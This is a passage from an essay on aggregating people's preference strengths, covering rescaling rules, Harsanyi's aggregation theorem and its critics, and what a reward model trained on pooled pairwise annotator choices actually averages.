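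They prove that narrow rules can go round in circles. Suppose ten annotators have these utilities:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four annotators | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Three annotators | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Three annotators | 1 | 2 | 0 |

When the developer offers two responses at a time, any narrow rule reduces to a vote. B beats A by seven to three, C beats B by seven to three, and A beats C by six to four, so the votes don't produce a consistent ranking. Applying equal range to all three responses gives C a total of 5.5, B 5 and A 4.5, a ranking the developer can use for every pair.

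A broad rule also lets one decision matter more to Ana than to Ben, but it requires knowing where each response falls among everything an annotator might ever have to judge. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that this makes broad rules much harder to use. They are looking for the correct standard and leave open how to apply it, but a developer with only a few comparisons from each annotator needs a rule that can be used with that data.

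### What the axioms assume

Economists call the rule that adds up equal-range utilities *relative utilitarianism*. Dhillon and Mertens prove that, for preferences over lotteries, it is the only rule that satisfies weakened versions of Arrow's axioms. They mainly weaken independence of irrelevant alternatives, dropping its requirement that the social ranking ignore how intense people's preferences are.

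Dhillon (1995), in *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, derives the same rule from three conditions, for at least four options and three people whose preferences are varied enough:

- Extended Pareto: divide everyone into two groups. If both groups' rankings put one lottery at least as high as another, so does society's. If one of the groups strictly prefers it, society does too.
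- Anonymity: exchanging people's preferences among them doesn't change the social ranking.
- Weak independence: adding options doesn't change the ranking of the others if, for each new option, there is a lottery over the old ones that everyone finds exactly as good.

The last condition doesn't protect B from C, because no lottery over A and B is as bad for Ben as C is.

Dhillon notes that she starts with no comparisons between people and ends with full comparability. She thinks all the axioms contribute, but if she had to pick one it would be anonymity, because it rules out using different scales for different people. Anonymity does more than make names irrelevant, because the rule's only input is how people rank lotteries. Bill, whose utilities were three times Bob's, ranks every lottery exactly as Bob does, so anonymity requires the rule to give them the same weight. The axioms therefore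 support equal range only if we have already decided to ignore whatever makes Bill's preferences stronger.

The main objection to the rule is that it gives a person who cares a little about everything the same range as a person who cares a great deal about everything. The effect is worse with a narrow menu of options. Suppose two responses differ by a comma, which Ben barely cares about, and one also contains an old insult that only Ana recognises. The rule counts Ben's preference and Ana's as 1 each.

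In *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, Karni and Weymark (2024) measure strength of preference by probabilities. If Ben finds A exactly as good as a lottery with a 90 per cent chance of B and a 10 per cent chance of C, his preference for B over A has strength 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Karni and Weymark add an impartiality axiom to Harsanyi's conditions for adding utilities. Under this axiom, two lotteries are equally good for society if only two people disagree about them and their opposed preferences are equally strong by this measure. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that using the measure to compare people is an ethical judgement, which treats everyone as having the same capacity for well-being even if they don't. They cite Robbins, who also thought that the assumption of equal capacity rests on ethics and can't be demonstrated scientifically.

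Karni and Weymark also report a counterexample to a result Dhillon used in the 1998 version of her proof, and say it is an open question whether her axioms are enough. Their proof uses different axioms, so relative utilitarianism doesn't depend on the answer.

### A hundred points each

A developer could also give each annotator 100 points to divide among the responses. Sen mentioned a rule of this kind to show that equal range isn't the only symmetrical choice. The worst option gets 0, and the rest get points in proportion to how far above the worst they are:

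100 × [u<sub>i</sub>(x) − min u<sub>i</sub>] / Σ<sub>y</sub> [u<sub>i</sub>(y) − min u<sub>i</sub>].

The rule is appealing because it gives everyone the same number of points to distribute, but people whose preferences are mirror images can get very different amounts of influence. Suppose there are ten responses. Dana loves one and is indifferent between the other nine, so her favourite gets all 100 points. Eli hates one and is indifferent between the other nine, so each of those gets about 11. Dana can put her favourite 100 points ahead of any other response, while Eli can put the others only about 11 points ahead of the one he hates. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject Sen's rule for this reason. We would need a reason to think that loving one option should count nine times as much as hating one.

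They then suggest a different kind of budget. Everyone starts out indifferent between all the options and gets the same credit to spend on moving away from indifference. The result depends on how we measure the distance moved:

- If only the biggest move counts, everyone ends up with the same range.
- If the cost is the sum of all the moves, everyone ends up with the same average distance from their median option.
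- If the cost is the ordinary straight-line distance, everyone ends up with the same variance.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer equal variance, which for n options uses the unit

s<sub>i</sub> = √[ (1/n) Σ<sub>x</sub> (u<sub>i</sub>(x) − m<sub>i</sub>)² ],

where m<sub>i</sub> is the person's average utility. They reach it by a second route too, using the idea of voting power. If a very small increase in anyone's weight should improve the expected decision by the same amount, as that person measures improvement, the variances must be equal. If the increase should only have the same chance of changing the decision, we must instead equalise the average difference between pairs of options. They find it more natural to count the size of the improvement as well as its chance, and so take both arguments to favour variance.

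Variance also handles some cases better than range does. Suppose Fay scores ten responses and cares only about factual errors. She gives five of them 1 and the other five 0. Gus gives one response 1, one response 0 and the other eight 0.5. Their ranges are the same, but Fay's preference between two randomly chosen responses has an average strength of 0.56, while Gus's has an average strength of 0.2. The standard deviations are 0.5 for Fay and 0.22 for Gus, so rescaling to equal variance makes Gus's numbers about 2.2 times as large relative to Fay's.

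In the paper's more extreme example, Sophie is 99 per cent confident in a version of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1 per cent confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. If both theories have the same range, telling one lie is as bad on the second theory as the worst possible outcome is on the first. So she mustn't lie to a murderer at her door, even to save her family.

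Equal variance has a problem because its result depends on how many options of each kind there are. If Ben's and Chloe's utility for C were −1 instead of −9, and A, B and C were on offer, Ana would add 2.12 to A, and Ben and Chloe would each add 1.22 to B, so B would win by 0.33. If we then added three copies of C that differ only in punctuation, which nobody cares about, A would win by 0.06. The copies would not affect equal range. A language model can produce any number of near-identical responses, so a developer using equal variance has to decide how much weight to give each one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues weight each option by the decision-maker's prior probability of facing it. They say a group would need to use one set of probabilities for everybody, even though people disagree about what is likely.

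### What a dollar is worth

Measuring preferences in money avoids this problem, since the price someone would pay to get A instead of B needn't depend on what else is on offer. For small amounts, the price is roughly [u<sub>i</sub>(A) − u<sub>i</sub>(B)] / λ<sub>i</sub>, where λ<sub>i</sub> is the utility of one more dollar to person i. Actual payments also give people a reason not to exaggerate. *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2009) describes schemes in which people bid money for public policies and the bids represent the strength of their preferences.

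Pivato's objection is that this favours the rich, because an extra dollar usually matters less to them. To see by how much, suppose that each person's utility for money is the natural logarithm of her wealth w, and that she prefers A to B with strength d. She will pay up to m dollars for A, where ln w − ln(w − m) = d. This gives

m = w(1 − e<sup>−d</sup>),

so someone with ten times the wealth pays ten times as much for a preference of the same strength.

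Suppose Ana has $10,000 and prefers A with strength 0.03, while Ben and Chloe have $100,000 each and prefer B with strength 0.01. Ana would pay about $296 for A, and Ben and Chloe would pay about $995 each for B. B wins by nearly $1,700, even though Ana's preference is stronger than Ben's and Chloe's combined.

The objection relies on a comparison between people. If there were no fact about whether a dollar matters more to Ana than to Ben, we couldn't say that money gives Ben too much weight. Someone who rejects all such comparisons can complain that it is unfair for the rich to get their way so often, but can't say that their preferences are weaker than their bids suggest. One could correct for wealth by dividing each bid by the bidder's income or by her highest bid, but that would be another rescaling rule.

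### Steps too small to notice

In *The Hedonical Calculus* (Edgeworth, 1879), the economist Francis Edgeworth took as his unit the smallest increase in pleasure a person can perceive, which he proposed is the same size for everyone. If one pleasure is n times as many of these steps above zero as another, giving it to one person is worth as much as giving the smaller pleasure to n people for the same length of time. He offered this as a practical principle and didn't claim it could withstand every metaphysical objection.

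A modern version replaces pleasure with preference. Most people can't taste the difference between coffee with 100 grains of sugar and coffee with 101, or between 101 and 102, but they can tell 100 from 500. So a person can be indifferent between each cup and the next but not between the first and the last, which the standard theory rules out. If u<sub>i</sub> is scaled so that person i notices a difference in it only when the difference is larger than δ<sub>i</sub>, the strength of her preference for A over B is [u<sub>i</sub>(A) − u<sub>i</sub>(B)] / δ<sub>i</sub>. *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2018) argues that this measure needs no information beyond people's choices. An earlier version, *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2016), shows that a very weak condition on society's preferences implies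 that society must add people's utilities with weights of 1/δ<sub>i</sub>.

Suppose the smallest difference Ana can notice is 0.5 on her own scale, while Ben can notice 0.1 on his and Chloe 0.25 on hers. Ana's preference for A is then 6 steps, and Ben's and Chloe's preferences for B are 10 and 4, so B wins by 8 steps. Adding C would not change this result. People also choose inconsistently between options they can barely tell apart, so the noise in their choices can supply a similar unit, as it does in reward models.

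However, a person can notice finer differences without caring more about them. A professional editor may notice forty steps between a clumsy paragraph and a polished one where a casual reader notices four. The rule then gives the editor ten times the reader's weight, even if both would give up equally much to have the polished version. It is also doubtful whether one person's steps are all the same size. *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* asks how anyone could know that going from no weight to a just noticeable one feels like as big a change as going from that weight to a just noticeably heavier one.

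Edgeworth thought that some people have a greater capacity for pleasure, that this capacity generally rises with evolution, and that those with more of it should get more of the means to happiness. He therefore didn't expect his unit of perception to give everyone equal influence. Equal range rules out such differences by setting everyone's total capacity equal, so it and Edgeworth's unit can measure the same thing only if everyone notices the same number of steps between their best and worst options.

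### An estimate or an equal say?

One defense of a rescaling rule is that it estimates true strengths of preference when we know nothing about how people differ. If R<sub>i</sub> is the true size of a person's range on a common scale, and v<sub>i</sub> is her utilities rescaled to run from 0 to 1, then her true strength of preference for A over B is R<sub>i</sub>[v<sub>i</sub>(A) − v<sub>i</sub>(B)]. If R<sub>i</sub> has the same expected value for everybody, whatever their v<sub>i</sub>, the expected total is that value times the sum of the rescaled differences. The option with the highest sum of rescaled utilities then also has the highest expected total utility.

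But the same argument works for standard deviations, and the two versions conflict. If Fay and Gus have the same expected range, Fay's expected standard deviation is more than twice his. Knowing nothing about either person doesn't tell us which of these quantities to treat as equal. To choose, we would need some evidence about people, for example that their strongest preferences tend to be about equally strong. The argument also needs a common scale on which R<sub>i</sub> has a size, so it can't help anyone who thinks there is no such scale.

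An estimate should also change when there is evidence. If the prompt is about Ana's medication and Ben is judging the answer's style, it would be unreasonable to keep following a narrow rule that treats their preferences as equally strong. With many annotators, random errors in people's units mostly cancel out, but errors that correlate with their opinions don't. If 600 people slightly prefer a joke that 400 people find deeply offensive, a narrow rule won't account for the minority's stronger preferences, even if we ask a hundred times as many people.

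The other defence is that everyone should have an equal say, whether or not their preferences are equally strong. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention a "utility monster", whose preferences are so strong that they would settle every decision. We might want to limit her influence even if we knew exactly how strong her preferences were. A group that thinks there is no fact about true strengths could also adopt a common scale as a fair way to reach agreement. This defence suits people better than moral theories, because ignoring a person can be unfair, and it is less clear that ignoring a theory can be.

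More than one rule could be called fair, though. Equalizing range, variance or the average difference between pairs gives people an equal say in some sense. Equal range also isn't obviously fair. Under that rule, Ben has little influence over the choice between A and B because he hates C, and he would have more if he were indifferent to C.

Preferentialists also have their own reason to hesitate. They wanted to add strengths because they thought satisfying a stronger preference matters more. If Ana's preference is stronger than Ben's and Chloe's together, giving everyone an equal say can require preferentialists to choose B, even though they know A would satisfy more preference overall. They can accept that for the sake of a fair procedure, but they then need a reason to value the procedure over the total.

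## If strengths can be compared, why add them?

Even if we could measure everyone's preferences in the same unit, a group wouldn't have to add the numbers. It could multiply them, for example, or choose the option that makes the largest individual loss as small as possible. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, observe that John Stuart Mill, Sidgwick and Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took the adding for granted. In their view, the first compelling argument for adding came from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*.

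By then, Pareto's followers had discredited the idea that social welfare is a sum of utilities. The economist Abram Bergson had suggested replacing the sum with whatever mathematical function fits one's own ethical judgements. Harsanyi showed that a few conditions on how a group ranks lotteries allow only one kind of function.

### Two coin tosses

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem has three premises:

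- Each person's ranking of lotteries meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so she acts as if she maximises expected utility.
- The group's ranking of lotteries meets the same axioms.
- If everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the group. If someone also strictly prefers it, the group strictly prefers it.

It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities,

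W = w<sub>1</sub>u<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>u<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>u<sub>n</sub> + constant,

and that every weight is positive.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof for two people that needs hardly any mathematics. Suppose a developer can give Ana and Ben different responses, so that any result for her can go with any result for him. Each has a utility scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Write W(a, b) for the group's utility when Ana gets a and Ben gets b, and set W(0, 0) = 0. Now compare two tosses of a fair coin:

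| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First toss | Ana gets a, Ben gets b | Both get 0 |
| Second toss | Ana gets a, Ben gets 0 | Ana gets 0, Ben gets b |

Ana has an even chance of a in both tosses, and Ben has an even chance of b. Neither minds which toss the developer uses, so the group can't mind either. Since the group goes by expected utility,

½W(a, b) + ½W(0, 0) = ½W(a, 0) + ½W(0, b),

which means that W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b).

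The last step finds W(a, 0). By the definition of her scale, Ana finds a for certain exactly as good as a lottery that gives her best result with probability a and her worst otherwise. If Ben gets 0 either way, the group has to agree with her, so W(a, 0) = a × W(1, 0). The same reasoning for Ben gives

W(a, b) = a × W(1, 0) + b × W(0, 1).

The two weights are W(1, 0), the value to the group of giving Ana her best and Ben his worst, and W(0, 1), the value of the reverse.

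Someone who cares about equality can object to the first step. If a and b are equally good, the first toss leaves Ana and Ben equally well off however the coin lands, while the second always leaves one of them with nothing. They could therefore prefer the first toss, even though neither Ana nor Ben does. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, traces one criticism of the second premise to the economist Peter Diamond. Suppose only one of two people can have a medicine, and it would be equally good to give it to either. The axioms imply that tossing a coin for it is no better than handing it to Ana, but many people think the toss is fairer.

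### Weights from nowhere

Even if we accept the premises, they don't determine the weights. In the earlier example, Ana prefers A by 3, and Ben and Chloe each prefer B by 1. A group that weights everyone equally chooses A, and a group that gives Ana half as much weight as the others chooses B. Both groups satisfy all of Harsanyi's conditions, as would a group that gave Ana a weight of a thousand.

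Halving Ana's numbers no longer changes the winner, because we can double her weight to compensate. But this only moves the problem of units into the weights. The weights also may not be unique. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, give the exact condition for uniqueness. It fails if, for instance, Ben and Chloe have the same utilities, because weights of 1 and 1 then produce the same group ranking as weights of 1.5 and 0.5.

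Harsanyi thought the theorem still supported comparisons between people. A rational person has to act as if she assigned probabilities to hypotheses, even if she has too little evidence to do so objectively. In the same way, he argued, a rational and impartial person has to act as if she compared people's utilities. But a group could give Ana extra weight because she is an expert or pays for the service, without thinking her preferences are any stronger.

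Gustafsson and Kowalczyk get equal weights by adding a principle of impartiality: two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Everyone's utility must then be the same function of well-being, apart from a constant that cancels out. However, this principle makes sense only if we can already compare how well off different people are.

### A sum of what?

Amartya Sen accepted the mathematics but denied that it supports utilitarianism. He argued that utilities derived from lotteries help predict choices under risk but needn't measure how well off anyone is. A preferentialist might similarly worry that they needn't measure strength of preference. For example, the doctor with five job offers put Boston at 80 when she chose between gambles and at 60 when she compared improvements.

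The difference can affect what the group should do. Suppose that, for both Ana and Ben, lottery utility is the square root of strength, measured from the worst option. One option gives each of them a strength of 5. Another gives Ana 10 and Ben 0. Their strengths add up to 10 either way, but their lottery utilities add up to about 4.5 for the first option and 3.2 for the second. Harsanyi's group therefore prefers the first option. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that this would be prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off.

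The economist John Weymark also argued that the group's ranking needn't be expressed as a sum. The axioms are about how people rank lotteries, and we describe those rankings with expected utilities only for convenience. If we replace each utility u with e<sup>u</sup>, every individual's options stay in the same order, but the group now has to multiply the individual values instead of adding them to keep its own ranking the same. In the example with three annotators and equal weights, A still wins, with a score of e³ × 1 × 1, or about 20, against 1 × e × e, or about 7.4, for B.

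In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves replies that Sen's question has no definite content. She compares it to asking whether a cubic package that is "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide. We can easily tell which of two cubes is bigger, but our use of the word doesn't settle whether "twice as big" means twice the side, twice the face area or twice the volume. The doorway needs to be twice as wide if it means twice the side, but only about 26 per cent wider if it means twice the volume.

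Greaves thinks "well-being" was in a similar state before decision theory. People agreed about which lives were better, but the word's meaning didn't determine when one gain was exactly twice as large as another. In her view, there was no older, more exact quantity that Harsanyi failed to measure, so he could settle the matter by definition and then prove that utilitarianism, in this sense, is true. She accepts the separate objection that he proved only a weighted version.

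Greaves considers rival definitions, such as counting the steps between states of happiness or measuring how fast certain neurons fire. She doubts that these would track how much a change matters to a person, whereas rankings of lotteries have at least some connection to it. That seems right about neurons, but preferentialists have a better rival, which is to ask people which of two improvements is larger. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call this method the most general, since it assumes nothing substantive about well-being. If the doctor's answers mean something, then whether her lottery utilities agree with them is a substantive question. If such questions are as unclear as Machina found them, then Greaves's reply works for strength of preference too.

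A preferentialist who adds up strengths instead of lottery utilities also has to give up one of Harsanyi's premises. If Ana's and Ben's lottery utilities are still the square roots of their strengths, they might face a choice between both ending up 4 above the worst option for certain and a coin toss that puts both at 10 or both at 0. Each prefers the certain option, since √4 = 2 and ½ × √10 is about 1.6. But the expected total strength is 8 for the certain option and 10 for the toss, so a group that maximises it would choose the toss even though everyone in it prefers the certain option.

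Fleurbaey and Mongin use this conflict to answer Sen. They start with a classical utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by adding up people's well-being, measured without reference to lotteries. They then suppose that she can extend her ranking to lotteries while meeting Harsanyi's conditions. Her ranking of outcomes can now be written both as a sum of well-being and as a sum of lottery utilities. They prove that, if people's utilities vary enough, the two sums can agree only if each person's lottery utility equals that person's well-being, up to a choice of zero and unit. Any other group that meets Harsanyi's conditions must therefore rank options by a weighted sum of well-being.

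Fleurbaey and Mongin claim to have shown only that Harsanyi's theorem is relevant to utilitarianism, not that utilitarianism is true. Greaves objects that they assume a definite quantity of well-being separate from lottery utility, and she thinks no such quantity exists. For a preferentialist who believes in measurable strengths, their result is more of a warning. Unless people's attitudes to gambles happen to match the strengths of their preferences, she can't both maximise the expected sum of strengths and always respect unanimous choices between gambles.

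### Leaving out the lotteries

Unanimity about gambles also matters less when people have different beliefs. Suppose Ana and Ben both want to bet their savings against each other on a match, because each is sure of winning. They agree to the bet only because at least one of them is wrong. Greaves reports the view that people have authority over their own tastes but not over the facts.

Harvey (1999), in *Aggregation of individuals' preference intensities into social preference intensity*, avoids this problem by replacing lotteries with exchanges of one outcome for another. The individuals and the group rank these exchanges by how strongly they prefer them. He proves a result analogous to Harsanyi's without assuming that people share beliefs about uncertain events.

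A simple case shows why addition appears here too. Suppose the developer improves Ana's response from 0 to a, once while Ben is at 0 and once while he is at b. Ana finds the two improvements equally large, and neither makes any difference to Ben. If the group has to agree whenever everyone finds two exchanges equally large, then

W(a, 0) − W(0, 0) = W(a, b) − W(0, b).

With W(0, 0) = 0, this is the same equation the coin tosses gave. The group now adds actual strengths of preference, so Sen's complaint about lotteries doesn't apply.

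But the argument assumes that the group has strengths of preference of its own, and that these follow the individuals' strengths very closely. Someone who gives priority to the worse off would say that raising Ana from 0 to 1 can matter more than raising her from 9 to 10, even if she finds the two steps equally large. We have little reason to accept the second assumption unless we already think that equal steps matter equally. The argument also leaves each person's weight open, as Harsanyi's version did.

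### What a change of units may not change

A different argument for adding starts from the information we have about people. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. He asked for four things:

- The rule produces a consistent ranking whatever the individuals' rankings are.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
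- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No one person's strict preferences always decide the result.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions. Sen showed that adding information about strength, by giving each person an interval scale, doesn't help if we can't compare the scales. A rule should give the same result for any two sets of numbers that represent the same facts, so without comparisons the result can't depend on which zero and unit we choose for each person.

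Halving Ana's numbers is one such change, and it shows that the sum fails this test. Every other way of using the sizes fails it too. By changing Ana's zero and unit, we can turn her 3 for A and 0 for B into 500 and 499, or into any other two numbers in the same order, and we can do the same for Ben and Chloe. Arrow's third condition stops the rule from using a third response to measure these gaps, so the rule can use only the order, and his theorem applies again. The rescaling rules avoid this by dropping the third condition, which is why a response that nobody ranked first could reverse the result between A and B.

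If people's units are comparable, we can still shift each person's zero separately, but we can't rescale one person's numbers alone. Halving only Ana's numbers would misrepresent how strong her preferences are compared with other people's, so the reversal it causes is not an objection to adding.

In 1977, the economists Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved that the unweighted sum is then the only rule that meets four further conditions. The rule must rank the options for every possible set of utilities, and its ranking of any two options must depend only on people's utilities for those two. Swapping utilities between people must not change the ranking. The rule must also rank one option above another if it is better for someone and worse for nobody.

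Two people are enough to show the main idea. Option X gives Ana 4 and Ben 0, and option Y gives Ana 1 and Ben 3, so the totals are equal. Since Ben's zero is arbitrary, we can add 1 to both of his numbers:

| | X | Y | X, Ben's zero moved | Y, Ben's zero moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Ben | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Y is now the same as X with the names swapped, so the two are equally good. This argument works whenever one person gains exactly what another loses.

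For three people, we can go from B to A in steps. First Ana gains 1 and Ben loses 1, which makes the outcome no better or worse. Then Ana gains 1 and Chloe loses 1, which again makes it no better or worse. Finally Ana gains 1 and nobody loses, which is an improvement, so A is better than B. The intermediate steps don't have to match actual responses, because the rule has to cover every possible set of utilities.

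However, the argument works only if we may move Ben's zero. If we can compare how well off people are, the original numbers show that Ben is at the bottom under X, and moving his zero would hide this. We might then prefer Y because its worst-off person is better off. When levels are comparable, a rule that gives priority to the worst off can satisfy all the other conditions. D'Aspremont and Gevers have therefore shown that adding is the right rule for someone who can compare only gains and losses. Their result fits the preferentialist's rule, which uses only gains and losses, but it gives her no reason to ignore levels if she can compare them.

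Arrow was not against adding strengths in principle. Gerasimou (2020) quotes him in *Intensinist Social Welfare and Ordinal Intensity-Efficient Allocations*: "I have no objection to adding them up if there's something to add." Gerasimou tries to use less information than adding requires, relying only on the order of each person's preference strengths. If two people's lists of strengths have the same length, he assumes that whoever places a preference higher on her list has the stronger preference. This assumption is a convention for comparing people, much like giving everyone the same range.

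### The stagehand

Even if adding is the only rule that suits our information, it may give morally unacceptable results. *Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics*, a draft paper, discusses a stagehand who collapses just before the curtain rises at an opera. Helping her straight away would briefly delay the show, but surely we should help her, however large the audience is.

Suppose each viewer's preference for avoiding the delay has strength 1, and the stagehand's preference for immediate help has strength 1,000,000. With 2,000 people in the hall, the sum favours helping her by 998,000. If the performance is also broadcast live to 50 million people, the sum favours leaving her on the floor by about 49 million. Making her preference a thousand times as strong would reverse this result, but adding 50 billion viewers would reverse it again. Only an infinitely strong preference would outweigh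 any number of viewers, and the axioms behind Harsanyi's theorem rule that out.

One reply is that we can't trust our intuitions about such large numbers. A trillion and a googol feel much the same to us, so we may underestimate what many small amounts add up to. Another reply uses Harsanyi's third premise. Suppose nobody knows who will collapse, and all 50 million people face the same risk. Under a policy of carrying on, each person has a one in 50 million chance of losing 1,000,000, an expected loss of 0.02, whereas under a policy of stopping, nearly everyone loses 1. If these numbers are also their lottery utilities, they would all choose to carry on. People do accept small risks of death for small benefits, for example by driving to the opera.

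The second reply is stronger, because it doesn't require doubting anyone's intuitions. But it relies on unanimity before people know what will happen to them, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk mention several philosophers who accept unanimity only when outcomes are certain. We already know that somebody will collapse and that she would object if she knew it would be her, and it isn't obvious that her ignorance should count against her.

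We could also compromise by adding up only preferences that are at least some fraction as strong as the strongest one on the other side. If the cutoff is a tenth, we ignore the viewers, but we still count how many people prefer each park when deciding which of two should get a playground. The problem is that a tiny difference in strength near the cutoff can matter more than a huge difference in numbers. Eleven people with preferences of strength 100,000 would outweigh the stagehand, but a billion people with preferences of strength 99,999 would be ignored.

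The draft raises a different problem for the compromise. Suppose a googol people have to wait a few minutes because the stage manager was chatting. If that is a catastrophe, our intuitions about small harms are badly wrong, so we shouldn't trust them in the stagehand's case either. If it isn't, then small harms to different people don't add up, even when nothing more serious is at stake. The draft favors the second answer and compares moral significance to sprinting ability. Usain Bolt is much faster than you or me, but it makes no sense to ask how many of us it would take to match his ability.

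The comparison works less well for gains and losses, which can be added even when levels can't. But we could agree on their sum and still see no reason to care about it. A common unit lets us add preferences, and the stagehand's case is about whether the sum should determine what we do.

### Nobody to compensate

John Rawls argued in 1971 that utilitarians don't take seriously the distinction between persons. If Ana goes to the dentist, she accepts a loss of 3 now for a gain of 5 later, and she gets the benefit herself. If Ana loses 3 so that Ben can gain 5, the sum is the same, but nobody compensates Ana.

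Utilitarians can reply that almost any rule sometimes makes one person lose for the sake of others. Under majority rule, Ana loses 3 so that Ben and Chloe can gain 1 each. Harsanyi's theorem also doesn't treat the group as one person. Each individual has her own ranking, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe the third premise as a kind of individualism, since it leaves no room for interests that belong only to the group. This answers the charge that adding must confuse many people with one, but it doesn't show that Ana has no complaint, since the sum would be no lower if she lost every time.

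Some people also object that the sum ignores equality. In reply, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about what goals to give an AI, warns against applying intuitions about distributing goods to distributing utility. If $1,000 is worth 20 to a poor person and 1 to a rich one, the sum already favors giving the money to the poor person. But this reply works only when the worse-off person has the stronger preference. If Ben already has nearly everything he wants and Ana has very little, Ben's preference of 5 still outweighs Ana's preference of 4.

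### Other people's business

The sum also counts preferences about how other people live. Suppose Dana wants to practise her religion, with strength 5, and ten neighbours each want her not to, with strength 1. The total is −5, so a group that adds strengths should stop her. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called wishes like the neighbours' *external* preferences and argued that counting them lets some people's prejudices reduce what others get.

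The obvious reply is to count only preferences about a person's own life, as some preferentialists already do, but this can mean overruling everyone. Say Ana and Ben would each like to eat meat, with strength 1, but each wants the other not to eat it, with strength 2. Both would then rather that neither of them ate meat than that both did. Yet if we ignore their wishes about each other, the total favors both eating meat by 2. A preferentialist could insist that unanimity matters only when it comes from preferences that count, but she would then need a separate argument for excluding the rest.

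The restriction would cause more trouble in reward learning. Annotators usually judge responses that other people will read, so most of their preferences are external in Dworkin's sense. A developer can't discard these preferences, because she hired the annotators to provide them. She could treat them as evidence about what users want, but then she should add the users' preferences, not the annotators'.

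### Small hopes and trained palates

People who have very little often learn to want little. Suppose a woman whose family never let her go to school has a preference of strength 2 for taking a reading class, and a comfortable man has a preference of strength 3 for a larger television. If there is money for only one, the television gives the larger total. Better measurement wouldn't help, since the numbers may already be accurate. Her preference is weak because she has spent years adjusting to what she could get.

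A preferentialist can reply that we should count what the woman would want if she knew what reading would do for her. That is plausible, but she may have to learn to read before she can fully know it, and by then she will be a different person in many ways. We would also need to know the strength of a preference she doesn't have yet. And we can't treat every modest wish as a sign of deprivation. A monk, for example, may want little because he has thought hard about what matters.

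Dworkin used expensive tastes to argue against the idea that everyone should be equally satisfied. Under that idea, someone who trained himself to need fine claret would be owed more money than a beer drinker. Adding strengths of preference doesn't have this result. If $100 of drink is worth 10 to the beer drinker and 2 to the claret drinker, the total is higher when the beer drinker gets the money.

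But people do gain under the sum by making their preferences stronger. Suppose five friends are choosing one wine to share. Four of them prefer the cheaper wine by 2 each, and the fifth, after years of costly tastings, prefers the other by 10. She wins by 2, though she would have lost without the tastings. One could say that she chose her taste and should live with the consequences, or that what counts is how much more disappointed she would be than the others. The first view at least distinguishes her from the woman who never went to school, who didn't choose her small hopes. To apply it, though, we would need to know how each person came to have her preferences, which we can't learn from how strong they are.

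## What does a reward model trained on pooled choices add up?

Suppose a developer accepts the preferentialist's rule and wants the response with the largest total strength of preference to get the highest score. In standard training, her annotators report only which of two responses they prefer, so the sizes of the reward model's scores come from how consistently people choose.

### Consistency as a unit

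Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, start from the usual model of a single annotator. Each response has a utility for Ana, but a random error makes it look a little better or worse to her when she judges it, and she picks whichever response looks better. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve whose width depends on a number τ, the probability that she picks A over B is

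P(A over B) = σ([u(A) − u(B)] / τ),

where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−t</sup>) is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. Solving for the utilities gives

[u(A) − u(B)] / τ = ln[P / (1 − P)].

If Ana picks A 95.3 per cent of the time, the odds are about 20 to 1 and their natural logarithm is 3. Her preference is then three times as large as her choice noise, τ. We can learn only this ratio from her choices, because a strength of 3 with a noise of 1 produces the same choices as a strength of 9 with a noise of 3.

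Choice noise is therefore another unit for rescaling people's utilities, like the just-noticeable difference. But the unit is common to everyone only if equal noise means the same thing for each person. Dong and colleagues set τ to 1 for all annotators for simplicity. An annotator may choose erratically because she is tired, in a hurry or reading in her second language, and none of these makes her preferences weaker. Like the editor who notices more steps than a casual reader, a careful annotator can also choose consistently without caring much.

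### Three probabilities and their average

When a developer pools the labels, each comparison counts in the same way whoever made it. If Ana, Ben and Chloe each compare A with B equally often, the share of labels in favour of A approaches the average of their probabilities,

p = (1/n) Σ σ([u<sub>i</sub>(A) − u<sub>i</sub>(B)] / τ<sub>i</sub>).

Write d for the difference in score, r(A) − r(B). The average loss per comparison is

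−p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(d)).

The slope of the loss with respect to d is σ(d) − p, where d is the first option's modeled reward minus the second's, and p is the annotators' average probability of choosing the first. The loss is therefore lowest when σ(d) = p. This means training fits the average of the annotators' choice probabilities, which may favor a different option than the average of their utilities does.

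| | Strength of preference for A over B | Probability of choosing A, equal noise | Probability of choosing A, Ana's noise tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +3 | 0.953 | 0.731 |
| Ben | −1 | 0.269 | 0.269 |
| Chloe | −1 | 0.269 | 0.269 |
| Sum of strengths, or average probability | +1 | 0.497 | 0.423 |

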